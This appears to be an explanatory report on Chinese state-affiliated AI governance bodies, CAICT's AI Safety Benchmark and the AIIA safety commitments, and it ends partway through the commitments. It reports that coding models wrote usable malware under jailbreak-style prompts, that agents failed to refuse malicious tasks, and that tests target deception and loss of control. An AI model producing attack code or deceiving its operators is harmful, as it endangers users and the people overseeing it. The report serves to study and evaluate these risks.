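# State-affiliated institutions doing technical AI governance work in China

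## The institutions, the ministries above them and the work they do

State-affiliated institutions do much of the technical work behind China's governance of artificial intelligence (AI). They test models, draft standards, watch for security flaws, write studies for regulators and meet foreign experts. Most of them have no power to make rules. They answer to a ministry, depend on city government funding, or belong to a university or the state's standards system, and officials above them decide which of their texts carry official weight. China has no single comprehensive AI law, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in China*, so much of what a Chinese developer has to do in practice is set out in documents these institutions drafted.

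### Technical AI governance and state affiliation

The usual definition of technical AI governance comes from *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024): "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". Such work can show where rules are needed. For example, engineers who track progress in video generation can give early warning of deepfakes. It can also help officials choose between policy instruments and provide the means to enforce rules. The paper sorts the work by what it enables people to do: evaluate systems and their effects (assessment), open systems and data to outside study (access), check developers' claims (verification), protect against theft and tampering (security), translate laws and principles into procedures and standards (operationalization), and track the field as a whole (ecosystem monitoring). Each category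 can apply to data, computing power, models or deployed products.

Most of the Chinese work falls under assessment and operationalization on that grid, with some under monitoring. Reuel and colleagues exclude research that aims directly at making a system safer. Under this distinction, a test of whether a model helps with weapons is governance work if somebody uses the result to decide whether to release the model, while a training method that makes the model refuse to help is safety research. Laboratories that do both kinds of work pay little attention to the distinction.

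An institution counts as state-affiliated if a ministry supervises it, a government founded or funds it, or a state agency directs it, and if it is not itself a regulator. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a public institution (a body that the state sets up outside the civil service proper) under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey that the think tank IAPS (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) published in October 2024, CAICT's experts often publish articles setting out the ministry's view and contribute to policy and legislation. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is less closely tied to the state. It receives part of its funding from the municipal government, and its stated purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry and produce original research. Safety is one of several areas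 it works on. Standards committees, such as National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), bring companies, institutes and agencies together under the national standards body. University institutes are the hardest to classify because the Communist Party has extensive control over Chinese universities in general. The IAPS survey therefore included only academic groups with unusually close connections to policymakers.

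| Body | Supervisor or founder (year of founding for newer bodies) | Main work related to AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT | MIIT | Third-party AI evaluations since 2018, policy papers, leadership of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) |
| China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) | MIIT | Standards for electronics and information technology, support for standards committees |
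| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | MIIT | Industry research and advice to the ministry |
| CNCERT, the national computer network emergency response centre | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Monitoring of cyber threats and public warnings, lately also about AI agents |
| TC260 | Standardization Administration of China (SAC) | Cybersecurity standards, including the main AI safety and security texts |
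| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai municipal government (2020) | Model development, the OpenCompass evaluation platform, safety benchmarks |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Beijing municipal government and the Ministry of Science and Technology (2018) | Model development, the FlagEval evaluation platform, an annual conference with a safety forum |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Several bodies in Beijing, with the municipal government (2024) | An ethics and safety assessment system, a "Safe AI Foundation Model" |
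| Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) | Tsinghua University (I-AIIG in 2020) | Policy research, an annual international forum, unofficial talks with US experts |

Some bodies only partly fit the definition. CAICT runs AIIA, but most of AIIA's several hundred members are large companies. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen is state-funded, and its director, Gao Wen, has written at length on how AI might escape human control. The laboratory also trains people in cyber offence and defence and has close links to the military. For these reasons, the IAPS survey describes it as a poor partner for foreign institutes. The Chinese AI Safety Network, which the scientist Zeng Yi announced in June 2024, had an English-only website and no close tie to the government.

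*Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the think tank IAPS, found that the functions of the AI safety institutes Britain and the United States set up in late 2023 were spread across several organizations in China. In August 2025, IAPS added a note to the survey's web page naming the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of several of these organizations, as the official Chinese counterpart to those institutes.

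Institutions under different authorities work together day to day. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a municipal institution, leads a working group on safety evaluations in the China Cyberspace Security Association, an industry association managed by the CAC, the censorship authority. Its members include CNCERT, BAAI, Tsinghua, Huawei, Baidu and Tencent. The group has produced a guide to evaluating the safety of multimodal models (models that handle images as well as text). Shanghai's municipal cyberspace office proposed the guide, and the laboratory drafted it with a city certification centre, a research institute of the police ministry and a subsidiary of SenseTime, a private computer-vision company.

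### What each ministry wants

The CAC is China's main office for online censorship, and it became the lead regulator of AI by extending that role. It first wrote rules for recommendation algorithms, then a three-year plan for all internet algorithms, and in 2023 it led the regulation of generative AI. Providers must now test a generative AI service and submit it for CAC review before launching it to the public. The CAC mainly wants to stop models from telling the public anything the party considers harmful, although the tests also cover bias, privacy and copyright. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that controlling online content was still the CAC's main expertise, and thought its lead might weaken as regulation moved on to other matters. The CAC's interests have widened since then, and in July 2026 it published an initiative on the global governance of AI agents, which are systems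 that carry out tasks on their own. If China ever blocked a model because it could copy itself or help with biological weapons, the CAC would probably be the office responsible.

MIIT treats AI as an industry to build. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, calls its role "tech support" in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*. It leads on industrial uses of AI, co-signs the CAC's regulations, and has CAICT and the industry standards bodies do much of the testing, evaluation and certification that supports those regulations. Carnegie Endowment (2022) described CAICT's work as a separate approach to AI governance from the CAC's. The *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which MIIT issued with the CAC's party office and other bodies, show MIIT's priorities. The principles include innovation, application and closeness to industry,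 and the targets for 2026 were at least 50 new national and sector standards and participation in at least 20 international ones, according to SESEC (2026), the office of Europe's seconded standards expert in China.

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) played a large part in China's early AI plans and led on some "soft law", such as ethics principles. After a reorganization in 2023, it became the office of a new party commission on science and technology, and Sheehan reports that people there compare it to the White House's science policy office. It focuses on long-range strategy and the research system. The Carnegie Endowment expected in 2023 that the ministry might become more prominent in regulation, but the evidence since then is mixed at best. When ten institutions issued final measures on AI ethics review in April 2026, AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors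 and lays out AI agent threats* named MIIT as the lead institution.

The Ministry of Public Security runs the police. It was one of four agencies behind the rules on labelling AI-generated content that took effect in September 2025, along with the CAC, MIIT and the broadcasting regulator, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Labels help the police to trace fraud and rumours. The ministry also contributes to research. A 2025 CAICT study had four authors, from CAICT, AIIA, MIIT and the police ministry, as the translator Jeffrey Ding notes in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*. The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, is concerned with leaks and foreign penetration. It entered the public discussion in March 2026, about a week after CNCERT warned about OpenClaw, an AI agent then spreading fast in China, the newsletter AI Safety in China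 reported.

The State Council, China's cabinet, created the SAC in 2001, and the market regulator now administers it. The SAC organizes the technical committees, represents China in the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and has to keep the ministries' standards from contradicting one another. It set up a national working group on AI standardization in 2018 (CESI, 2021). Two years later, it issued the *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards System* (2020) jointly with the CAC, MOST and others. It wants consistent standards at home and influence over international ones, and has less of a stake than the other bodies in what any one AI standard contains.

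None of these bodies is clearly responsible for severe risk from the most capable models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 analysis of prospects for a US–China dialogue, lists eight ministries and agencies with a stake, plus CnAISDA, but finds no evaluator of frontier risk with clear authority. It describes a similar problem in Washington.

### The ladder of rules

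AI rules in China range in authority from statutes down to committee advice. The middle levels follow the National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017).

| Rung | Who issues it | Formal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding | Cybersecurity Law |
| Departmental measure | One ministry or several | Binding | Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023 |
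| Mandatory national standard (GB) | State Council, or a body it authorizes | Binding; nobody may make, sell or import a product that fails it | Method for labelling AI-generated content |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | SAC | Voluntary | AI management systems, after the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Industry standard | The ministry in charge of the industry | Voluntary; only where no recommended national standard exists | MIIT's telecoms standards |
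| Group standard | Associations and alliances | Voluntary, or as members agree | A 2022 standard on assessing how well organizations manage AI risk |
| Technical document | SAC or a committee's secretariat | Guidance | TC260's practice guide on deploying AI agents |

Officials may issue mandatory standards only for health, safety of life and property, national security, the environment and basic needs of economic and social management. For recommended standards, the law requires a technical committee with "broad representation" to do the drafting. The institutes take part in the drafting through such committees, which include TC260 and its counterpart for general AI standards, known as SC42.

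The right-hand end of the "formal force" column is misleading, though, because a document can be binding in practice without being formally mandatory. TC260 published its *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* in February 2024 as a technical document, the category with the least formal force. But the Interim Measures of 2023, which are binding, require providers to carry out a security assessment and file it with the cyberspace authorities, and TC260's document specifies what the assessment should test. Officials reviewing a filing need criteria, and they can use the ones in this document. A provider may in theory ignore it, but would then have to persuade the CAC in some other way that its service is fit to launch, and few companies would choose to do that. TC260 soon began turning the document into a national standard.

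China Briefing, a business advisory publication, describes the same pattern across recommended standards, which regulators use to judge compliance with the cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. The pattern matters more since China took a comprehensive AI law off its 2025 legislative agenda and relied on pilots, standards and narrow rules.

Voluntary standards can also gain force in two less visible ways. The first is legal. Under the Standardization Law, a company must announce which standards it follows, including voluntary ones, and is then liable in civil law if its products fall short of them. The second is through the market. Digital Policy Alert's *National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardisation released Intelligence grading* (2026) records that on 30 April 2026 the SAC released guidance on grading the intelligence of AI devices. The guidance has no formal force,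 but leading firms are already piloting it and a catalogue of graded products is planned. SESEC's *AI Terminal Intelligence Grading Standards Published for Consumer Products* (2026) therefore expects informal gatekeeping.

### *Anquan*

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists tend to use "safety" for harm from a system that behaves badly and "security" for attacks, theft or threats to the state. A translator's choice between the two can change what a document seems to be about. The official English title of TC260's February 2024 text is "Basic *security* requirements", but the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University translated it as "Basic *Safety* Requirements". The first title suggests network security and the second suggests the work of a British AI safety institute, but neither suggests that the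 text also covers political control of outputs. Ding avoids the choice by writing "safety/security".

The meaning of *anquan* varies widely, even within single projects. On a governance platform that the Shanghai AI Laboratory launched in 2022, it meant resistance to common adversarial attacks, which are inputs crafted to make a model fail. BAAI's FlagEval has a category called "Safety and values", whose headings include network, political, ideological, cultural and economic *anquan*. A model does badly in this category if it slanders the party's leaders or questions the socialist market economy. The category also tests whether a model discloses private data or helps with crime. A total score for "safety" does not show which of these tests a model passed.

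"Controllable" (*kekong*), which often appears beside *anquan* in official slogans, raises a similar problem. It has meant political control over AI, protection of networks, and a preference for domestic over foreign technology. The *Chinese AISI Counterparts* survey cites Sheehan's view that the party's long-standing demand for "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" AI historically concerned national security and sovereign control, and had little to do with whether a system does what its operators intend. A leader's use of the phrase is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that they worry about machines escaping human control.

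### What leaders have said about loss of control

Explicit official language about losing control of AI came late. Gao Wen briefed the Politburo on AI in 2018, but the published theme was the technology's "healthy development". In July 2024 the party's leadership resolved to build a system for supervising AI *anquan*. In January 2025 one of the country's seven top officials warned of unrestrained AI competition at Davos, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). That July, SpaceDaily reported, Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai that society still needed a consensus on balancing development and security. Neither speech focused on loss of control. According to *AI Safety in China*, experts at the World Internet Conference, an event close to the CAC, published a report in late 2025 with much more on frontier risk than before, but official accounts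 of the main sessions barely mentioned AI.

Xi Jinping spoke of loss of control in January 2026, at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general. On 17 July he opened WAIC in person. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi 2026), he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, calls the speech his first known reference to loss-of-control risk specific to AI.

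She doubts that it shows concern about alignment, the problem of making advanced systems pursue the goals their designers intend. An essay in the party's main theory journal a day earlier had treated human control more broadly, as the preservation of human judgment and power. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group sees a real shift in posture, since leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks. She links the shift to Chinese models nearing the frontier, but leaves open whether the motive is strategic or opportunistic. She also notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models. The doubt about alignment seems right for now, but Xi did list specific tasks: monitoring, early warning and emergency response. CNCERT, CAICT and TC260 already do this work in some form. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing of capabilities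 before release.

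## CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark

CAICT already does some of the testing that Schaefer expects to see more of. In April 2024 the institute published the first results of its AI Safety Benchmark, a set of test questions and scoring rules that it built with a committee of the industry alliance AIIA. The first version mostly tested for offensive, illegal or politically unacceptable output. Version 2.0, released on 10 February 2026, also covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, but the results CAICT had published by that spring came from a much narrower set of tests.

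### The Fangsheng platform and the first version

CAICT already had a large business testing AI products when it turned to safety. Its "trustworthy AI" evaluations of 2021 mainly checked how useful products were, such as how well a system translated, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* finds little in them that bears on safety. An MIIT laboratory inside CAICT tested 107 products and services from more than 60 companies in 2021 alone. CAICT launched a platform for testing large models in 2022 and updated it in 2023. The third version, Fangsheng, is named after the earliest standardized measure in Chinese history. CAICT released it with BAAI, Tianjin University and a state laboratory for cognitive intelligence. By March 2024, CAICT had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organizations, including Huawei, Baidu and the start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax.

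The AI Safety Benchmark is the safety component of Fangsheng, a platform that rates products on measures ranging from raw ability to the maturity of the service. In a June 2024 report on the platform, CAICT listed support for regulators as one of Fangsheng's four main purposes. The report also compared the hidden risks of AI to a sword of Damocles and cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's worry that AI might take over from humanity.

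In 2024 the benchmark's question bank held 400,000 questions, all in Chinese, some with images or video. CAICT sorted them into three groups. The first, "social ethics", covered bias, insults, public morality and harm to a user's mental or physical health. The second tested whether a model leaks personal data or company secrets. The third, "bottom lines and red lines", covered illegal and politically sensitive content. In August 2024 CAICT added attack methods to the plain questions. These include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The newsletter AI Safety in China summarizes the original framework as content safety, adversarial safety and application safety.

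One heading under social ethics, "AI consciousness", came closer to Hinton's concern. It had two parts, "anti-human inclinations" and an item that the IAPS survey translates as "appeals for rights" and Ding as "appeal for power". The Chinese words for "rights" and "power" sound the same and differ by one character. IAPS considered a misprint possible, since CAICT's chart contained other typing errors, but settled on "rights" because Chinese legal writers use the phrase in that sense. Ding's translation makes the item look like a test for power-seeking, a standard worry in research on loss of control. If IAPS is right, CAICT may only have wanted to stop chatbots from saying that they deserve rights. In either case, the test records a model's written answers to questions, which give little evidence about what the model would do if it had access to tools and a reason to mislead its operators.

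### How a test round works

A round begins with a public call for models, such as the one CAICT issued in August 2024, shortly before its third-quarter test. AIIA helps find participants among its members, which Ding cites as one reason the benchmark has kept going. For 2026, CAICT invited Chinese companies to register in the spring, scheduled the tests for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish the results afterwards, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

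The procedure resembles CAICT's other product assessments. In the same year, CAICT opened a first round of assessments for AI marketing and customer service platforms. It invited companies already running these platforms, and suppliers of products such as call-centre systems and knowledge bases, to register by scanning a QR code before 30 June.

The first safety round tested eight language models. Seven came from Chinese companies or state-backed laboratories: Alibaba's Qwen1.5, Zhipu's ChatGLM3, SenseTime's SenseChat, BAAI's AquilaChat2, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternLM, and models from Baichuan and the security company 360. The eighth was Meta's Llama 2, whose weights were free to download, so CAICT probably tested it without Meta's help. BAAI, whose model was among those tested, had helped CAICT build Fangsheng.

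CAICT asked the models 7,343 questions in that round, less than 2% of the full question bank. The questions fell into 12 categories. Three concerned bias, over gender, ethnicity or religion. The other nine were pornography, violence, dangerous chemicals, public morality and order, anti-human tendencies, psychological pressure, company secrets, personal information and intellectual property. Only "dangerous chemicals" clearly overlaps with the weapons risks that Western safety institutes test for.

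Each model received two scores. The responsibility score is the share of questions that it answered accurately and appropriately. The safety score also counts refusals as successes. If a model gets *n* questions, answers *a* of them well and refuses *r*, then

- responsibility score = *a* / *n*
- safety score = (*a* + *r*) / *n*

The safety score exceeds the responsibility score by *r* / *n*, the share of questions the model declined. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions well, refuses 200 and gives bad answers to 100. It scores 70% for responsibility and 90% for safety. A model that refused everything would score 0% and 100%. Reporting both scores makes it possible to spot a developer who makes a model "safe" by making it useless, which a safety score alone would reward.

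Both scores depend on what the markers consider appropriate. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, from an international industry consortium, uses specialized models to judge answers against a written standard, and grades systems partly relative to others available. CAICT's scores are simple proportions, so a stricter or looser marker changes them directly. On politically sensitive questions, the markers' standard of what is appropriate is that of the Chinese Communist Party.

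CAICT published the names of the eight models and their scores, but did not say which score belonged to which model. It did the same in later rounds. A company can still use its own result in sales, so it can show customers a good result and keep a bad one private. Several experts told IAPS that being able to use results in sales is an important reason why companies take part. In March 2024 a trade website announced that a Baidu product had reached the "highest level" in another CAICT assessment, on knowledge management.

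Anonymity may be a condition of participation, and it is not unique to China. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported that Britain's AI Safety Institute, in its first results in May 2024, referred to five models by the names of colours and did not identify them or their developers. CAICT had been slightly more open a month earlier, since it named the participants.

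### Tester, adviser and partner

It is not publicly clear whether companies pay CAICT for the safety tests, or whether MIIT or the alliance covers the cost. Chinese companies do pay for related services. For ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, a writer posed as a student start-up and asked online vendors for help with a CAC filing. The vendors quoted between ¥15,000 and ¥80,000 (about $2,000 to $11,000). Larger firms such as RealAI sell adversarial testing and monitoring as well as paperwork. Companies pay for evidence of safety largely because the CAC requires some of it before launch.

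CAICT tests companies that it also works with in other ways. It advises MIIT, provides AIIA's secretariat and drafts standards. Its terminal laboratory, for instance, drafted an industry standard on the security of AI devices, which CAICT discussed with device makers, chip designers, internet companies and telecoms operators at a meeting hosted by the video company Kuaishou. The laboratory also developed M-ARC, a tool that CAICT offers for checking the risks of AI agents on mobile phones. CAICT's researchers also write papers with the companies. *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng et al., 2025), written by staff of Alibaba, CAICT and Nanjing University, presents a test of factual knowledge related to safety. Nine of the 15 models in CAICT's coding test that year were Alibaba's.

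This has practical advantages. People who have watched models fail can write better standards and quickly tell the ministry about a new kind of failure. Companies may also share more with an institute they know. But CAICT has an interest in rules that call for the kind of testing it offers, and in keeping companies willing to come back. It has also promised to use testing to help implement the safety pledges that AIIA's members made, according to Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). None of this is evidence that CAICT marks its partners leniently, and the coding results in particular were unflattering, but outsiders can't tell whether it does as long as the scores are anonymous.

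### Results from 2024 to early 2026

In the summer of 2025 Ding looked again at three Chinese safety benchmarks that had attracted attention at their launch. As he reported in ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, the testing group SuperCLUE had not added models to its safety benchmark since January 2024, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Flames page had stood unchanged since December 2023. CAICT was still publishing every quarter. He added figures from its hallucination test in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The main published results are these:

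| Round | Systems tested | Measure | Published finding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | 8 language models | Responsibility and safety scores on 7,343 questions | Two scores per model, without its name | *Chinese AISI Counterparts* |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 9 multimodal and 7 language models | Resistance to attacks such as prompt injection | Scores not linked to companies | ChinAI |
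| Hallucination test, 2025 | 15 models | Rate of invented or false content | Above 10% for every model, with a wide range | ChinAI |
| Coding test, July 2025 | 15 open-source coding models | Risk level, from "controllable" to "high" | 1 controllable, 3 low, 9 medium, 2 high | ChinAI |
| First quarter of 2026 | Agents that run on a user's device | Harmful output; refusal of unsafe or malicious tasks | Little harmful output, but many agents did not refuse reliably | AI Safety in China |

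The hallucination and coding tests led to a disagreement about whether the benchmark was narrowing. CAICT's update for the first quarter of 2025, published on 8 May, dealt only with hallucination, while the first round had covered 12 categories. Ding took this as part of a trend towards narrower tests, but withdrew the claim in March 2026 because he had missed the detailed work on coding models. AI Safety in China nonetheless maintains that the published results did narrow in 2025, to hallucination and coding security. This seems right about the number of topics, since the 2025 results contained nothing new about bias, private data or "anti-human inclinations". But the coding test went much deeper than a few hundred questions on each topic could, and it covered a risk closer to the concerns of foreign safety institutes.

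Of the 15 coding models CAICT tested, nine came from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu's GLM series and two from DeepSeek. CAICT checked whether the models would malfunction, by writing faulty code or inventing things that don't exist, and whether users could misuse them to produce malware. It checked for both problems in tasks where the model turns a description into code, rewrites existing code, or explains code in words.

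The first type of task produced the most worrying results. AI Safety in China reports that non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of their attempts, and that 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used more advanced prompt attacks, the models refused fewer than 40% of the requests. They resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for a malicious purpose. The third type of task also produced errors, but CAICT thought it less open to misuse. Judging how much danger the models add would also require knowing how often the same non-experts succeed without them, using a search engine or ready-made hacking tools.

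CAICT withheld most of the names in this test too, but the totals support one inference. Eleven of the 15 models were at medium or high risk, and only six of the 15 were from Zhipu and DeepSeek, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been at medium or high risk. The totals don't support a similar inference about the two high-risk models.

In November 2025 CAICT also reported tests of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. CAICT and Ant Group, a financial technology company, examined the largest version of DeepSeek's R1 and found sensitive content in 6% of the reasoning processes. CAICT called this a new type of content security risk. A filter that checks only the final answer would miss it. In another Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, the rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to induce such output. Developers could act on these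 findings, as they could on those about the coding models, though the 200% increase is hard to interpret without the starting rate.

CAICT's first results of 2026 covered agents that run on a phone or similar device, whereas earlier tests had covered the text that models write. The agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This suggests that a good score on the older content tests does not carry over to agents. A chatbot that avoids forbidden words may still do damage once it can operate other software.

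### What version 2.0 added and what CAICT has tested

Version 2.0 keeps the three original dimensions and adds three more. Frontier safety covers self-awareness in models, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Scenario safety covers settings such as energy, finance and transport. The third addition covers agents and the platforms they run on. AI Safety in China calls the new version the most comprehensive overhaul of the benchmark so far.

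The new framework tells developers and officials which risks CAICT considers worth testing. It does not commit CAICT to testing all of them soon. The call for the 2026 assessments used five categories of its own, and Ding gives an example from each:

- internal safety, such as the security of coding models
- platforms, such as the trustworthiness of tools for developing large models
- applications, such as the security of AI smartphones
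- AI used for security work, such as agents that automate it
- infrastructure, under which CAICT listed an assessment of the "autonomy rate" of AI coding

Most of these examples are commercial products, and the fourth measures how well AI helps with security rather than how safe the AI is. AI Safety in China found that the categories for the first half of 2026 covered only part of version 2.0, and as of April it was unclear when CAICT would test the full range of frontier and scenario risks and publish the results. The on-device agent results belong to the new agent dimension and don't address deception, self-awareness or loss of control. CAICT planned the next tests for June and July 2026, so any frontier results from that round would be published in the second half of the year.

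There are ordinary reasons for a delay. Deception is harder to test than gender bias, which a tester can mark by reading the answer. A model that deceives well will give an acceptable answer, so the test has to create a situation in which the tester knows the truth and can check whether the model hides it. Misuse tests in biology or chemistry need experts, and publishing the details can be dangerous. Companies also have less reason to volunteer for these tests. A certificate for a secure coding assistant helps to sell it, while few customers ask whether a model might escape its operators' control. Regulators have not pressed companies to take part so far. ChinaTalk notes that the CAC's rules rarely emphasize weapons misuse or misalignment, and that weak results by leading Chinese companies on such tests have drawn little official response.

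### CAICT's view of loss of control

CAICT's research reports mentioned loss of control well before the benchmark did so explicitly. A November 2023 "blue paper" on large models linked the danger to the difficulty of predicting what a model will be able to do after training, and cited researchers' warnings that powerful models could "surpass human intelligence and become the dominant force on Earth". The same paper discussed sexist stereotypes, cyberattacks, students who have ChatGPT write their essays, and a widening gap between rich and poor countries. It called for countries to develop tests together, on condition that they respect one another's "cultural diversity" and "political security". A CAICT white paper on digital governance a month later mentioned concerns about human extinction but did not examine them.

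CAICT stated its priorities most clearly in a 58-page report on AI safety released on 24 November 2025. The report divides frontier risks in models into "alignment resistance" and self-awareness. As an example of self-awareness, it cites AI agents that talked to each other in a non-human language. This is weak evidence, since programs can exchange compressed signals without being self-aware.

CAICT then proposes to rank risks for governance by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. Risks that are serious, likely and already present in current systems come first. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are likely and the technology is mature, but the harm is fairly limited, so they get medium priority. Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning systems with broadly human-level abilities) get "medium-low"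 priority. CAICT accepts that the harm would be very severe, but considers it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. Applications still at the proof-of-concept stage and risks with a limited reach come last.

This ordering is defensible for an institute that has to advise on this year's rules. Data leaks already have victims, and officials know how to deal with them. A regulation against a failure that nobody has yet observed is hard to write and harder to enforce. But the method handles extreme outcomes poorly. A harm that is a tenth as likely as another but a thousand times worse causes a hundred times as much damage on average. A scale from low to very high can't express such differences, so deducting two points for likelihood and maturity may cancel out even the greatest severity. Low maturity is also a reason to prepare early if the technology is changing fast. CAICT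 partly concedes this by asking for long-term monitoring and technical preparation as capabilities advance.

On this reading, version 2.0 follows from the report, even though it appeared only eleven weeks later and gave frontier safety its own heading. A test for loss of control is a form of monitoring, and an institute can prepare one even while it regards the danger as remote. Cyber misuse already happens, so the ranking also helps explain why CAICT published work on coding models first.

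The report's omission of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is more puzzling. AI Safety in China found it surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed those risks. CAICT's comparison of benchmarks in the report suggests one explanation. It says Chinese and foreign evaluators use similar methods, but foreign ones concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

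### A second benchmark under the same ministry

In 2026 another MIIT institute, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began work on its own safety benchmark. The South China Morning Post reported some time after June that the centre was recruiting companies and experts to help build it. The centre said that current frameworks do not meet the complex needs of safety governance, and that industry needs a standardized platform to support compliance. That criticism would apply to CAICT's benchmark, though the centre may not have had it in mind.

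The planned benchmark has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Within these, it is meant to cover 31 specific risks in five categories. The centre intends to combine human oversight with stress tests and automated "fuzzing", a software security method that feeds a system many altered or malformed inputs to find failures. It aims to reduce hallucinations, data leaks and jailbreaks.

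The new benchmark looks more like CAICT's 2024 benchmark than version 2.0, because none of its six dimensions is devoted to loss of control or weapons. It is likely meant to help companies prepare for CAC filings, since it covers 31 risks and ChinaTalk reports that the keyword lists companies must prepare for a filing also have to cover 31 risk categories. If the two sets of risks match, companies could use an MIIT institute's platform to practice for a review that the CAC conducts. This would fit MIIT's usual role of providing technical support for the CAC's rules.

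It is less clear why one ministry needs two such benchmarks. The centre may want to serve industrial companies that CAICT's tests don't reach, or it may want a share of a growing field. CNCERT has entered the field too. Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026) reports that CNCERT announced an initiative on AI cybersecurity testing on 18 May 2026, under the guidance of several agencies, including the CAC. More testers could check one another's results, but only if they publish enough to compare them. If companies can choose among testers and keep poor scores private, they will tend to choose the test that suits them.

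## The industry alliance's safety commitments

CAICT also collects safety commitments from companies through AIIA, the alliance that helps it find companies to test. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed six commitments that CAICT had drafted and published through AIIA. They promised to test their models, manage the risks and tell the public about them. Unlike the signatories of a similar pledge at a summit in Seoul seven months earlier, they did not promise to hold back a model that proved too dangerous.

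### How CAICT acts through AIIA

A group of institutions founded AIIA in October 2017 to help carry out the State Council's AI development plan of that year. Four central bodies led the group: MIIT, the CAC, the science ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, counted 567 named members on AIIA's March 2020 list, including 511 companies, 31 academic institutions and 21 government entities. State-owned enterprises and government members made up nearly half of the vice-chairs but only 9% of ordinary members.

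Luong and Arnold concluded that AIIA's activities probably followed the central government's priorities where these differed from what companies wanted. They inferred this mostly from who held AIIA's senior positions, which is suggestive but doesn't show how AIIA settled any actual disagreement. They also found that the state used AIIA to distribute money. The winner of its 2018 medical AI competition received ¥500,000 in cash, ¥6 million in research subsidies over three years and ¥20 million from a state-backed fund. Sums like these matter little to Alibaba, but they might make a start-up reluctant to antagonize AIIA.

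SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026) reports that AIIA has 1,439 members and 45 working groups, up from 10 groups at the time of the earlier study. AIIA published 58 technical specifications in 2025.

CAICT provides the alliance's secretariat and shares leaders with it. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also AIIA's secretary-general, and Wei Kai, who presented AIIA's latest annual report, works at CAICT. Through AIIA, CAICT can write a text, invite members to sign it and present it as industry self-regulation. Companies know that MIIT backs the invitation. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) points out that this backing gives the promises particular weight, because industry initiatives in China usually stay close to government priorities.

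### The six commitments of December 2024

The companies signed on 24 December, according to Concordia AI. The English text, China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), has six points:

1. **Risk management.** Each company names a leader responsible for safety and security, sets up a specialized team and manages risks throughout development and deployment. It defines "realistic safety risk baselines" and takes appropriate measures when it releases open-source models.
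2. **Testing.** Specialists red-team models (attack them to find weaknesses) before each release or update. For large models, the tests concentrate on understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
3. **Data.** The company guards its training data against poisoning, which means deliberate corruption by an attacker. It encrypts operational data and restricts access to it.
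4. **Infrastructure.** It monitors the hardware and software on which its systems run, carries out regular penetration tests and prepares for incidents.
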